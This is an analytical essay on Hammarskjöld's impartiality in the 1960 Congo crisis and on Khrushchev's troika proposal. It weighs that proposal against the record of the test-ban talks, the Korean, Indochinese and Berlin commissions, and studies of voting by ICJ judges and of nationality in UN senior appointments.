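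De Witte also charged that the UN paid Congolese soldiers on condition that they did nothing to stop Kasavubu's "coup", using money that Washington had secretly supplied. Urquhart agreed that the money, a million dollars, was American, but wrote that Cordier asked for it on 6 September, after the dismissals, because the garrison's 4,000 soldiers had no food and had long gone unpaid. Lumumba approved the arrangements on 9 September and expressed his appreciation two days later. That makes a bribe against Lumumba unlikely. Mobutu still benefited, because the army had just been fed and paid when he used it to take power on 14 September.

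### What Hammarskjöld told the Americans

The cables damage Hammarskjöld most where they record his opinions. Cordier had urged Washington to send an official to Leopoldville to see what the Soviets were doing there. Hammarskjöld passed this on without endorsing it. Late on 5 September he advised the Americans to be careful about the timing, because they might "kill off a good, new man", one who at least opposed the East even if he did not favour the West. He probably meant Ileo, but possibly Kasavubu. He asked the Americans to keep him informed and in effect to consult him about the timing. He also said his main aim was now to "explode" what the Soviets were up to, and that the UN's hands had to be "absolutely clean" for this.

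De Witte quotes Hammarskjöld as secretly telling American diplomats that "Lumumba must be broken", and Urquhart did not dispute the quotation in his reply. Hammarskjöld used the same verb in October, when he said he planned to "break" Tshombe by getting rid of his Belgian advisers. So he probably meant ending a man's political power and nothing more violent, and he was willing to use the word about politicians on opposite sides. Even so, Lumumba was the prime minister who had asked for UN help, and Hammarskjöld was discussing his fall with a great power that wanted him gone.

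Khrushchev was therefore right about Hammarskjöld's sympathies, at least in September 1960. In his defence, Hammarskjöld later argued at Oxford that an official may have sympathies as long as they do not determine his actions. Events after Mobutu's coup were a better test of whether he met that standard than the night of 5 September, because by then the rules he had announced favoured Lumumba.

### Mobutu and the guard on Lumumba's house

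Mobutu announced that he was "neutralising" both rival governments and put a group of young technicians, the College of Commissioners, in charge of the country. Urquhart wrote in The New York Review of Books in October 2001 that Hammarskjöld refused to recognise Mobutu. The UN said it aimed to reconcile Kasavubu with Lumumba and reopen parliament. UN troops guarded Lumumba in his official residence and would not let Mobutu's soldiers arrest him, though Timberlake had been urging Kasavubu and Mobutu to do so.

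The US State Department's *243. Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations* (1960) is the best single piece of evidence in Hammarskjöld's favour. In it, American diplomats report that on 15 October they asked him to move Lumumba out of the prime minister's residence, because living there made Lumumba look like the prime minister. Hammarskjöld replied that he still regarded Lumumba as prime minister. He said Kasavubu had dismissed Lumumba legally, but the dismissal had never taken proper effect because Ileo's government had never gone before parliament. He called the warrant for Lumumba's arrest clearly improper. When the diplomats asked for other steps that would strengthen Lumumba's rivals, he said this was a perfectly valid objective for the United States but could not be one for the UN.

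He added that the UN had to act on principles, which had earlier helped Kasavubu and were now helping Lumumba. The American diplomats estimated that he would be "delighted to see Lumumba out of way" but felt he could no longer take any part in it. If they were right, he was keeping his own preference out of his actions, which is close to what he meant by neutral action. But the words "no longer" suggest that the Americans thought he had taken some part before.

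They thought that Soviet attacks on the Secretary-General, and criticism from Asian and African governments, had pushed him towards an accommodation with Lumumba. If they were right, he was acting more impartially partly because governments were watching him, and not only because of his conscience. That would support the neutral states that wanted more voices around him.

The UN's protection of Lumumba had limits. Hammarskjöld told the Americans that Ghanaian soldiers had been reprimanded for guarding Lumumba while he travelled around the city. A day earlier Heinrich Wieschhoff, one of Hammarskjöld's advisers, had told the US mission that the best thing Mobutu could do was isolate Lumumba with a tight cordon around the house. De Witte claims that the UN and the United States agreed to keep Lumumba locked up, which Timberlake described as his "political death". Wieschhoff's remark falls well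 short of an agreement, but it shows that at least one senior UN official was content to see Lumumba confined.

The UN troops around Lumumba's house also kept him alive. Urquhart, citing a US Senate inquiry, wrote that the Eisenhower administration had authorised the CIA to assassinate Lumumba, and that the guard was one reason it failed. The United States threatened to withdraw its support for ONUC over Hammarskjöld's policy, but he did not give way. In November the Americans got the General Assembly to seat Kasavubu's delegation against Hammarskjöld's advice.

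### Lumumba's capture and murder

Five days after that vote, Lumumba hid in the back of a car during a rainstorm and left for Stanleyville. Rajeshwar Dayal, the Indian diplomat who now headed the operation, ordered UN troops not to interfere with Lumumba's movements or with his pursuers. He was applying the rule against joining internal conflicts. Mobutu's soldiers caught Lumumba at Mweka, in Kasai, and flew him back to Leopoldville.

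De Witte wrote that Lumumba had asked for UN protection before his capture, and that ONUC's commander, Carl von Horn, had refused it. Urquhart stressed that UN officials had repeatedly told Lumumba he would be leaving the house at his own risk. Colin Legum, a journalist who knew Lumumba, recalled being in Dayal's office when Dayal gave Lumumba this warning by telephone. Urquhart thought that the UN could have been sure of saving Lumumba only by taking him into protective custody before the soldiers reached him, and that Lumumba would have resented this violently. Another letter to The New York Review of Books argued that a rescue at Mweka might have got Lumumba killed on the spot, because many of the army's soldiers in Kasai were Luba, the people Lumumba's troops had massacred in August.

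These are serious objections, but Urquhart himself did not clear the UN of blame. He wrote that ONUC had missed "the last, slim chance" of saving Lumumba, and he listed the failure with Rwanda and Srebrenica. Dayal's order treated both sides alike, which put Lumumba at a disadvantage because he was travelling by car and his opponents had soldiers.

Hammarskjöld demanded a fair hearing for Lumumba, but Lumumba's captors ignored the demand. According to Urquhart, they first planned to send him to Kasai, where the Luba leader had sworn to kill him, but changed their minds when they found UN troops on the airfield there. In January 1961 they flew him to Katanga instead. Tshombe and his ministers decided that evening to execute him, and a firing squad shot him and two companions with Belgian officers present. The UN force had some 16,000 lightly armed soldiers in a country the size of Western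 Europe, which undermines De Witte's claim that it could simply have overwhelmed everyone. But the change of destination shows that even a few UN soldiers in the right place could make the captors alter their plans.

According to Urquhart, the UN did not know about Lumumba's transfer in advance. Belgian officials did, although they denied it for years. In *Dispatching Lumumba*, Melvern quotes Wigny insisting that he had learned of it from the press. De Witte's research led the Belgian parliament to set up an inquiry, which concluded in 2001 that some members of the Belgian government were morally responsible for the circumstances that led to Lumumba's death.

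### The new mandate of February 1961

On 21 February 1961, days after the world learned of Lumumba's murder, the Security Council authorised ONUC to use force as a last resort to prevent civil war. It also called for Belgian and other foreign officers, political advisers and mercenaries to leave the Congo, and for parliament to meet again.

De Witte thinks the timing shows the UN was not impartial, since the West and the UN favoured reopening parliament only once Lumumba was dead. This is unfair to Hammarskjöld, who had been calling for parliament to reopen since September. The criticism applies better to the Security Council, which gave ONUC stronger powers only after the murder of Lumumba, who had most wanted ONUC to act against Katanga.

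Hammarskjöld then used those powers in ways that Western governments disliked. By September 1961 UN troops were fighting in Katanga and demanding the expulsion of foreign officers, and the new American ambassador was pressing him about it, as Gullion (1961) reported in *109. Telegram From the Embassy in the Congo*. Urquhart took charge of the UN operation in Katanga after Hammarskjöld's death. Tshombe agreed to end the secession after two weeks of heavy fighting, but it continued into 1963.

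ONUC depended on the United States. The US State Department's *12. Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* records a 1961 appeal, apparently from Hammarskjöld, for a "strenuous diplomatic effort" by Washington to obtain soldiers from countries such as Senegal and Mexico and to stop Ghana from withdrawing its own. Even an official with no sympathies would have had to consider Washington's reaction when he needed its help to keep his force together.

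### Did Hammarskjöld mean to favour the West?

Historians still disagree about whether the UN was impartial in the Congo. Gibbs studied American, British and UN archives for July to September 1960 and found a pro-Western tilt. De Witte went much further and called the UN the most important vehicle for destroying the Congolese government. Urquhart thought this claim "ridiculous". Melber (2012), in *Dag Hammarskjöld, the United Nations and Africa*, wrote that the big powers had mistaken Hammarskjöld for a humble servant of their interests, and praised his even-handedness.

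Urquhart had served in the operation as chief assistant to Ralph Bunche, its first head, so he was defending his own record too. He pointed out that Hammarskjöld quarrelled at least as much with Belgium and the United States as with the Soviet Union. He also thought it inconceivable that Bunche, a Black American who had worked for decolonisation throughout his UN career, would have joined a neocolonial plot. According to Africa Is Country's *How the Congo crisis reshaped international relations* (2017), policymakers in London and Washington worried that African and Asian states were gaining influence over the UN, which suggests that the UN was not their instrument.

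De Witte tends to dismiss such evidence as material for public consumption. That may be a good reason to discount Hammarskjöld's speeches, but it does not apply to the cable of 15 October, because that conversation was secret and Hammarskjöld was refusing to help the people who, on De Witte's account, were his partners. Urquhart, by contrast, relied heavily on Hammarskjöld's public statements and published principles, which are poor evidence about a man who was privately advising the Americans on how not to spoil an anti-Soviet politician's chances.

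The evidence best fits the view that Hammarskjöld distrusted Lumumba and wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of the Congo. In early September he let these views affect how closely he worked with Washington, and he accepted emergency measures that suited those views. From October he resisted American pressure to go further. None of the cables discussed here shows him ordering the airport and radio closures to bring Lumumba down, and Cordier, who was responsible for the closures on the ground, faced a real danger of fighting.

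New documents may not settle the matter, because much of the dispute is now about how to interpret a record that both sides know well. De Witte said Stuart Reid's *The Lumumba Plot* (2023) was the first publication in more than twenty years to shed new light on the crisis, but complained that Reid had missed how the events were connected.

The effects of the UN's actions are much clearer than the intentions behind them. The terms for entering Katanga, the closures and the order not to interfere with Lumumba's pursuers all hurt Lumumba more than his opponents, though the guard on his house is the main exception to this pattern. This was partly because his foreign ally, the Soviet Union, was weak. *Imbalance of power*, a study based partly on declassified Soviet documents, concluded that it lacked the military means to guarantee his government's survival. Belgium already had officers in Katanga,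 while Soviet help had to arrive by air, so a ban on flights was bound to hurt Lumumba's side most. Given his weakness, he might have fallen even if the UN had done nothing.

### Was any neutral act available?

Nkrumah, who supported Lumumba, argued that the UN should not even have tried to be neutral. On 23 September 1960 he told the UN General Assembly that the UN need not help every country that asks, but that once it has gone in, it must not stop the lawful government that invited it from governing. It could not preserve law and order, he said, while staying neutral between "the legal authorities and the law breakers". He called a soldier who disobeys his officer in order to loot a mutineer, and said the same of a colonel who turns his troops against the authority that appointed him. Nkrumah's own soldiers had gone to help Lumumba's government, and the UN had used them to keep the prime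 minister away from his own radio station.

This argument is strong in the case of Mobutu, who had no constitutional claim to power, and fairly strong in the case of Katanga. Refusing to help either a government or a rebel province is a political choice, because it treats a lawful claim and an unlawful one as equals. Even an official who says he is only keeping order needs some view of which authority he is upholding.

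The argument gives much less guidance about 5 September, when Kasavubu and Lumumba dismissed each other. Nkrumah described the two together as the legal government, since both held office under the constitution. Cordier could not decide what to do by supporting the legal authorities, because the dispute was over which man held legal authority. After 22 November the rule could even have worked against Lumumba, whose pursuers served the side that the Assembly had just seated. Nkrumah might have answered that the UN should follow the Congolese parliament and not the Assembly, and he did ask the UN to uphold the parliamentary framework. But Kasavubu denied that his decisions needed parliament's approval, so an official who deferred to parliament would have been taking Lumumba's side on that point.

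Some of the UN's options may have been less partial than others. Cordier could have kept the radio station open to both leaders under UN guard, roughly as it operated a week later, though this might not have prevented riots. Hammarskjöld could have told the Council that Kasavubu had asked for the airports to close, and left the constitutional question to others.

The Council also chose not to examine the situation in the Congo firsthand. On 9 September the Soviet Union proposed that it meet in Leopoldville, as Lumumba had requested. Ceylon supported the idea while expressing the utmost confidence in Hammarskjöld. The American delegate objected that meeting there would cast serious doubt on how the UN had run the operation, and the Council rejected the proposal by 6 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. It then relied largely on Hammarskjöld's account to judge the closures, which he had endorsed.

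## How have executives made up of rivals' representatives performed?

The United Nations never adopted the troika, so there is no record of its performance to compare with Hammarskjöld's. Khrushchev had denied that a three-member executive would be paralysed, while Nehru had warned that a split executive could not act quickly. The best evidence on who was right comes from the nuclear test-ban talks, where Moscow asked for the same arrangement, and from several bodies of the 1940s and 1950s in which rivals or their chosen representatives served together.

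### Who would send the inspectors?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958. The Western powers wanted an international organisation to check compliance. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), it would have had 160 to 170 control posts around the world, each with a staff of 61. That comes to about 10,000 people, at a time when the whole UN Secretariat had a little over 4,000.

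Governments could detect most big explosions from a distance with their own instruments. Small underground explosions were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, so inspectors might have to visit the site. Under the Western plan, a single Administrator would run the detection system from day to day and oversee these visits. He would have little discretion about when to order one, since any event that met criteria fixed in advance would qualify. A state that tried to keep the inspectors out would be breaking the treaty.

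The Soviet Union at first wanted a commission of states to direct everything, with no chief executive. The three nuclear powers would have to agree on all major questions, including whether to send an inspection team. Over the next two years it accepted an Administrator, probably from an uncommitted country, whose appointment would need the consent of all three powers. In July 1960 the three also agreed that he should have five deputies, two from each side and a first deputy from an uncommitted state. The Soviet delegation also offered to give up its veto over sending inspectors if the West would accept a yearly quota of inspections. Jacobson and Stein concluded that by the middle of 1960 the design of the organisation was no longer the main obstacle to a treaty.

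On 21 March 1961, Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, withdrew his government's agreement to a single Administrator. He did so at the start of the session, before the new Kennedy administration's delegate could present its concessions. Tsarapkin wanted to replace the Administrator and his deputies with an Administrative Council of three, with one member from each of Khrushchev's blocs. The members would have to agree on every step.

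Western governments understood the troika proposal to mean a veto for each member. Menzies, in *Statement by the Prime Minister*, told Australians that the three would have to decide unanimously. Tsarapkin never quite confirmed this. When Western delegates asked whether the council would vote, he said only that its members would "act in agreement". He very likely meant a veto, though, since Moscow wanted protection against being outvoted.

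### The American objection

John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, set out the American objection in an April 1961 memorandum, reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. He thought that requiring all three members to concur would in effect nullify independent inspection. He added that if governments applied the same rule to general disarmament, they could not rely on those controls either.

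If instruments had detected a suspicious tremor in Siberia, a Soviet refusal to admit inspectors would have violated the Western plan, and other governments could have acted on that violation. Under the council, the Soviet member could lawfully have voted against sending inspectors, and the other states would have had only the tremor to act on.

Western officials feared this situation most. According to Jacobson and Stein, they worried that they would know the Soviet Union was cheating but be unable to prove it. Their only real sanction was to resume their own tests, and they believed they would need evidence strong enough to convince their voters and the uncommitted states. They may have been too pessimistic about their governments' ability to persuade their own public.

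I think the objection is right about inspection, even if one sympathises with Khrushchev about the Congo. A veto over the use of troops protects a state from being attacked in the UN's name, but a veto over inspection lets a state that breaks its promises avoid being found out, which harms the states that keep theirs. Khrushchev proposed the same three-member body for both purposes without discussing this difference.

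The Soviet Union did have something to lose from inspectors, because keeping its military sites secret gave it an advantage. But the quota that its own delegation had offered to accept would have dealt with much of this risk. If each side may demand a fixed number of visits a year, the host knows the most it will have to reveal, and nobody has to approve each visit. The United States wanted 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and in May 1961 it suggested between 12 and 20, depending on how many tremors the instruments recorded. Khrushchev would accept three. The gap was wide, but the two sides were at least arguing about a number. A council that had to agree on every step would have brought back the veto that the quota was meant to replace.

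The American delegation preferred to offer Moscow equality one level higher, on the control commission. Its new proposal gave the commission eleven members, with four from each side and three from uncommitted states. Arthur Dean, the chief American delegate, argued in a cable published as *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24* that this gave the Russians all the protection they needed. He overstated his case, because four votes out of eleven could not block an ordinary majority decision and the Soviet Union would still have depended on the three uncommitted members. Moscow accepted the numbers on 7 April but kept its demand for the council.

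On 30 August the United States made a more useful offer, to let any seven members of the commission dismiss the Administrator. The Soviet group and the three neutral states together had seven votes, so Moscow could have removed an Administrator without any Western votes if it had persuaded all three neutrals that he was biased. It had never had that power over Hammarskjöld. The delegates never discussed the offer, because that evening the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests.

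### The exchange in Vienna

Kennedy raised the test ban with Khrushchev when they met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records what he told congressional leaders about the talk two days later. By his account, Khrushchev insisted on the troika, repeated that nobody was neutral, and said that control in those circumstances was a form of espionage. Khrushchev wanted to merge the test-ban talks with the negotiations on general disarmament. Kennedy replied that this would be a mistake, because general disarmament talks had made no progress in fifteen years.

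Khrushchev also complained that the American plan would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party", according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. This complaint is broader than a charge of bias, because even a fair Administrator would have been a third party with power over Soviet territory.

The Soviet Union was trying to restrict the Administrator well before the Congo crisis. In December 1959 it proposed a clause making him "directly subordinated" to the commission in everything he did, and asked for two deputies to represent the two sides. Jacobson and Stein regarded the troika as only a slight change from that position. Khrushchev blamed the Congo for his insistence on the troika, and Time quoted Tsarapkin as vowing that Moscow would never again be "caught with a neutral" as it had been at the UN. The crisis probably hardened a view that Soviet negotiators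 already held.

Time also reported that Khrushchev called the troika basic and not negotiable. Yet he handed Kennedy a note in Vienna implying that he would drop it if the two sides solved the test ban and general disarmament together. In his March cable, Dean had guessed the opposite, that Moscow would accept a single Administrator for the test ban and keep the troika for general disarmament. That bargain would have made more sense if Khrushchev mainly worried about partiality, because a biased official is much more dangerous to a country that has given up its weapons. His actual offer fits better with a worry about secrecy, which matters less once everyone has disarmed. After the meeting, the State Department told its embassies that secrecy still seemed strategically important to the Soviets.

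He may also have wanted no treaty at all that year. Experts estimated that the Soviet test series that began in September 1961 had taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year, so preparations were probably under way when Tsarapkin first demanded the council.

### A treaty without inspectors

Two days after the first Soviet test, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban tests in the atmosphere without any international control. Khrushchev rejected the offer on 9 September. In November the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that relied on national instruments, but it also wanted a halt to underground tests until the two sides agreed on how to control them. The West refused that condition, but it had now admitted that it could do without an international organisation for at least some kinds of test.

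The two sides reached agreement on this basis in Moscow in July 1963. Khrushchev opened the talks by ruling out even the two or three inspections he had once accepted, and the negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They initialled the treaty ten days later. It has no Administrator, council or inspectors. Each government watches the others with its own equipment and may withdraw if it thinks events have endangered its security.

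The treaty therefore did not settle whether one official or three should run an inspectorate. The parties promised only what each could check for itself, so they left out underground tests, for which the West had wanted inspectors. This omission was a fairly serious drawback. The United States began preparing a series of larger underground tests in August 1963, the month it signed the treaty.

### Korea: four members and no tie-breaker

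The Korean armistice of July 1953 created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which did on a smaller scale what the test-ban council would have done. It had to check that neither side brought in more troops or better weapons. The UN Command, which had fought for the South, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice called all four neutral because none had sent combat troops to the war, although Poland and Czechoslovakia were Soviet allies.

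The commission had twenty inspection teams, each with nominees from both sides. Ten sat at agreed ports of entry, five in each half of the country, and ten were mobile teams that could investigate alleged violations elsewhere. The commission itself had two members nominated by each side and no chairman to break a tie, so it could make a finding only if at least one member went against the side that had nominated it.

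That seldom happened on anything important. The Swedish and Swiss members complained that the northern authorities let the teams see very little. The Polish and Czechoslovak members accused the UN Command of violations, and by the spring of 1954 the two pairs were issuing memoranda that contradicted each other. Many South Koreans regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors as communist spies, and crowds demonstrated against them. Including both sides' representatives gave each side a witness, but each also had to allow people it suspected of being the other's agents into its ports.

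In June 1956 the UN Command made the teams leave the South, and the teams in the North withdrew as well. A year later the Command announced that it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons because, it said, the North had already broken it. The commission's members could not agree on whether this was true. The commission stayed at Panmunjom, on the armistice line, with very little to inspect.

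The armistice set up a separate commission for prisoners who refused to go home. It consisted of the same four countries plus India, which chaired it, and it decided by majority vote. It could therefore reach decisions when the two pairs disagreed, but India had to take the blame for them.

### Indochina: a neutral with the deciding vote

The Geneva agreements of 1954, which ended France's war in Indochina, set up supervisory commissions for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Each consisted of Canada from the West, Poland from the Soviet bloc, and non-aligned India as chair. The commissions are the closest real equivalent to Khrushchev's troika, although they could only investigate and recommend.

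In Vietnam the commission decided most questions by majority vote, but it needed unanimity on questions about violations that might restart the war, such as one side's forces entering the other's zone. If the members could not agree on such a question, they sent majority and minority reports to the governments that had attended the Geneva conference. This was a sensible way to handle a veto, because the dissenting member could block a formal decision but could not keep the others' findings secret.

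The commission was most useful in its first year, when French forces withdrew to the south, the communist-led Viet Minh withdrew to the north, and more than 800,000 civilians moved south. Both armies wanted to separate, and the agreement set out the zones and the timetable, so the three members had relatively little to argue about. The commission had much less influence once the two Vietnamese governments no longer wanted what it was supervising. For example, it could not make them hold the elections planned for 1956.

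Its two best-known reports on the later war were both split. In June 1962 India and Canada, with Poland dissenting, found that North Vietnam was sending men and arms into the South to overthrow its government, and that South Vietnam had broken the agreement by accepting American military aid and making arrangements with the United States that amounted to a military alliance. In February 1965 India and Poland reported the American and South Vietnamese air strikes on the North, and Canada added a statement blaming North Vietnam's aggression. India was in the majority both times, and each bloc's member was outvoted once.

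So the commission could still reach findings, but neither bloc had the guarantee Khrushchev had promised. The findings depended on India, whose interests and foreign policy inevitably affected its judgement. A single neutral official would have had much the same influence, except that India had to hear the Canadian and Polish arguments before deciding.

The 1962 report also shows how rival membership can make a finding more credible. Canada, a NATO ally of the United States, signed a finding against another American ally and American military aid. A reader who suspected India of favouring the communists would have had trouble explaining Canada's signature that way. Washington could have dismissed the same finding much more easily if it had come from only India and Poland. Outsiders therefore learn most from a signature when it goes against the signer's own side, but members chosen for their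 loyalty may rarely sign such findings.

The great powers negotiated over the troika directly at the conference on Laos. Time reported that in 1961 the Soviet delegate, Georgy Pushkin, told the American negotiator that a troika meant "three beautiful horses moving smoothly in stride, pulling a sled". Under the protocol that the conference adopted in 1962, a majority of the commission could start an investigation and decide how to run it. Conclusions on violations and all recommendations had to be unanimous, but a report could record where the members differed.

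This partly met the American objection in the test-ban talks, since no member could stop the others from investigating. But the voting rule was of little help, because the commission also needed the Laotian government's agreement for investigations it began itself, and the communist Pathet Lao kept inspectors out of much of the territory it held. By the October 1962 deadline for foreign troops to withdraw, the commission's checkpoints had counted only 40 North Vietnamese leaving. American officials believed that thousands had stayed.

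### Berlin: unanimity and routine

The four powers that occupied Germany in 1945 took on the much harder task of governing. The Allied Control Council was responsible for Germany as a whole, and the Allied Kommandatura for Berlin. Each had an American, a British, a French and a Soviet member, and every decision required all four to agree.

The Allied bodies governing occupied Germany and Berlin agreed on a good deal at first. The Control Council repealed Nazi laws and formally abolished the state of Prussia, and the Kommandatura approved a temporary constitution for Berlin and let the city hold elections in 1946. The wartime allies already shared an aim on most of these matters. In June 1947 the city assembly elected Ernst Reuter, an anti-communist Social Democrat, as mayor. The Soviet member of the Kommandatura vetoed his confirmation, which was enough to keep him out of office, and a deputy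 had to act in his place.

The bodies then broke down altogether. The Soviet representative walked out of the Control Council in March 1948 and out of the Kommandatura in June, after long quarrels over Germany's political and economic future. The powers had failed to agree on a common currency, and each side introduced its own. Days after the second walkout, the Soviet Union blockaded western Berlin. The unanimity rule had not stopped either side from acting alone, because each had troops and administrators in its own zone.

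Soviet and Western officers worked together at the Berlin Air Safety Centre, which handled flight information for the air corridors into the city, until 1990. They did so even during the blockade, when the Western powers were using those corridors to defeat it. The officers had a narrow job with settled procedures, and neither side wanted its aircraft to collide. A Soviet officer could refuse to guarantee a flight's safety, but in Western practice this did not stop the flight. The centre's record gives some encouragement about co-operation between rivals, but less about executives, because its members made few decisions on anyone else's behalf.

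### When everyone signs

The test-ban talks themselves started from a report that both sides had signed. In 1958 panels of scientists from East and West met in Geneva and agreed on how to detect nuclear explosions. They could agree on how far apart control posts should be and what instruments the posts needed, though they could not have settled whether a ban was wise. Diplomats on both sides based their negotiations on the report for about three years, which they would hardly have done with a report by Western scientists alone.

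The experts jointly signed the 1958 report, but technical disputes divided the conference again from January 1959, and further meetings of scientists failed to end them. In November 1961 the Soviet government in effect abandoned the report by proposing to rely on national instruments. A government finds it awkward to reject a finding that its own experts have signed, but it can still do so if it changes its mind about the treaty.

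### Illustration: the arithmetic of vetoes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-member executive has 20 decisions to make and each member can veto any of them. If each member independently blocks a decision with probability 0.2, the probability that all three let it through is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. About 10 of the 20 would then pass, even though each member approves four out of five on average. If two votes out of three were enough, the probability would rise to 0.896, and about 18 would pass.

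Real members' objections are correlated. If all three always objected to the same decisions, 16 of the 20 would pass. Rivals are more likely to object to different decisions, because what harms one often helps another. If no two members ever objected to the same decision, each would veto a different four and only 8 would pass. Under majority rule all 20 would pass, with each member outvoted on four. The more opposed the members are, the more decisions their vetoes block, and the more each member will want a veto.

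Bargaining can allow more decisions to pass. In the case where only 8 pass, suppose the Western and Soviet members each block four that the other wants. If they agree to drop all eight objections, 16 decisions pass and only the neutral member's four vetoes remain. Such a deal requires each side to care more about the four decisions it gains than about the four it gives up. The Geneva negotiators made some progress in this way in 1960. The Western powers wanted to ensure that the post of Administrator would never be vacant, the Soviet Union wanted deputies from each side, and each gave some ground on the other's concern.

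But a member that can trade its vetoes may also block decisions it does not mind, to get something in return for letting them through. If this raised each member's probability of blocking a decision from 0.2 to 0.3, and the members then failed to strike a deal, only about 7 of the 20 decisions would pass.

The count also gives every decision equal weight. A council that approved 19 of 20 inspections would look very co-operative, but if the one it blocked was at the site of a secret test, the other 19 would have been worth very little.

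## How impartial have single international officials proved?

Unlike the troika, the independent international civil service that Hammarskjöld defended has existed for about eighty years. Governments on both sides of the Cold War were pressuring it before he took office.

### American investigators and Soviet loans

In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and a subcommittee of the US Senate began asking American members of the Secretariat whether they were or had been communists. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Trygve Lie dismissed a number of them, and he let the Federal Bureau of Investigation work from an office inside UN headquarters. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans whom the UN employed or wanted to employ.

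Hammarskjöld said in his Oxford lecture that the charges concerned a small number of people and rested largely on inference. He treated the outcome as a success for the UN. It had no investigators of its own, so it would accept information from governments about applicants, but the Secretary-General would make the final decision. Dismissing someone because a government suspected him, or on evidence the government would not disclose, would amount to taking instructions, which Article 100 forbids. He said the United States had recognised this principle in its own procedures.

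That account is too favourable because it leaves out the people who had already lost their jobs. In August 1953 the UN's staff tribunal ruled in favour of eleven of the dismissed Americans. Hammarskjöld refused to take any of them back, so they received compensation. Washington opposed even that until the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had no right to refuse payment. Hammarskjöld removed the FBI from the building, but the loyalty checks continued until an American court ruled against them in 1986. The rule on independence survived with help from judges, but any American on the staff could see that relying on it might lead to dismissal.

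The Soviet Union had less need for investigations, because it lent its officials to the UN for a few years at a time and decided what they would do when they came home. It also made them hand over part of their UN salaries. Hammarskjöld warned against relying on borrowed officials, though he did not name the Soviet Union. He wanted a Secretariat that could recruit from everywhere without some of its members serving "two masters".

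Arkady Shevchenko was the Soviet under-secretary for political affairs at the UN from 1973 until he defected to the United States in 1978. In his memoirs he wrote that he had kept working for Moscow while at the UN, that many of his Soviet colleagues there were intelligence officers, and that he had also passed secrets to the CIA for more than two years. A defector has reasons to please his hosts, but Shevchenko was also admitting that he had broken his own oath by serving both governments.

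All this shows that governments tried hard to influence international officials, but not how often their efforts changed the officials' decisions. Finding that out requires cases in which people of different nationalities decided the same question.

### Do judges favour their own states?

Judges on the International Court of Justice vote by name, so their votes can be checked for bias. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) tested statistically whether judges favoured the states that appointed them, using data from 1946 to 2004. Judges sided with their own or their appointing state about 90 per cent of the time. When their own state was not involved, they tended to favour states about as rich as their own.

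Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2016, using 270 votes by individual judges in 18 cases where the Court had ruled on the substance. They coded each vote as for the state that brought the case or for the state that answered it. Judges with no tie to either side split almost evenly, 119 to 116. Judges with a tie to the state bringing the case voted for it 15 times out of 17, and those with a tie to the other side voted for that side 16 times out of 18. Judges with a tie to a state were therefore 37 to 40 percentage points more likely to vote for it than judges with no tie to either side.

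Ma and Guo also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They did not find the effect of wealth that Posner and de Figueiredo had reported. Similarity of political system also made no difference once they accounted for nationality, and a shared language had at most a weak effect. The finding about a judge's own state is therefore solid, but the findings about wider sympathies are less certain.

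In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) used the Court's divided votes up to January 2023 to place each judge on a scale, based on who tended to vote with whom. He then compared the judges' positions with how their home states voted in the General Assembly. The main division on the Court was between more and less pro-Western judges, much as it is among governments. Judges from more pro-Western states were also less likely to favour anti-Western states that came before them. Because he left out unanimous decisions, his results exaggerate how far politics divides the Court as a whole.

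None of these studies can show why a judge voted as he did. A judge who votes for his own country may be obeying it or sympathising with it, or he may have learned his law in the same places as the officials who wrote its case. A state that appoints a judge for a single case will also naturally look for a lawyer who already finds its argument convincing, and such a judge could vote for that state in good conscience. In Ma and Guo's sample, 33 of the 35 judges with a tie had been appointed for a single case.

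An older count by Suh suggests that how judges are appointed matters a good deal. According to Ma and Guo, he found that about 91 per cent of judges appointed for one case supported the government that had appointed them, compared with about 70 per cent of permanent judges whose home state was involved. The permanent judges, who resemble the officials Hammarskjöld had in mind, still favoured their home states, but much less strongly.

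Judges appointed for a single case resemble the members of a troika. Both sides had a judge in 17 of the 18 cases Ma and Guo examined, and in 13 of those the two judges voted on opposite sides. On a bench of fifteen or more, opposing votes cancel out and the many other judges decide the case. In an executive of three, only one other member would be left to decide.

A Secretary-General cannot be tested in a similar way, because only one person holds the office at a time. Nobody can compare what Hammarskjöld did about the Congo's airports with what fourteen colleagues of other nationalities would have done in the same situation.

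### Who gets the senior posts?

The nationalities of senior UN staff lend some support to Khrushchev's complaint about hiring. *Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker, 2014) examined senior Secretariat officials from 1947 onwards and found that small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most overrepresented. Democracy, spending on diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted a country's share of senior posts, even after allowing for the UN's requirement of competence and integrity. American influence had declined, but the Secretariat remained pro-American compared with the world at large.

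The permanent members of the Security Council are also overrepresented in senior UN posts. They make up less than 3 per cent of the membership but received more than 20 per cent of senior nominations between 1995 and 2022, according to New York University research cited in The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). The group of Western European and similar states, with 15 per cent of the membership, received about 48 per cent of senior appointments.

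Some countries keep the same senior UN post for years. The General Assembly has said that, as a general rule, a senior official's successor should not come from the same country. Yet the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* points out that since 2007 several departments have passed between nationals of the same country. Britain has kept the humanitarian office this way, and Russia has kept the counter-terrorism office.

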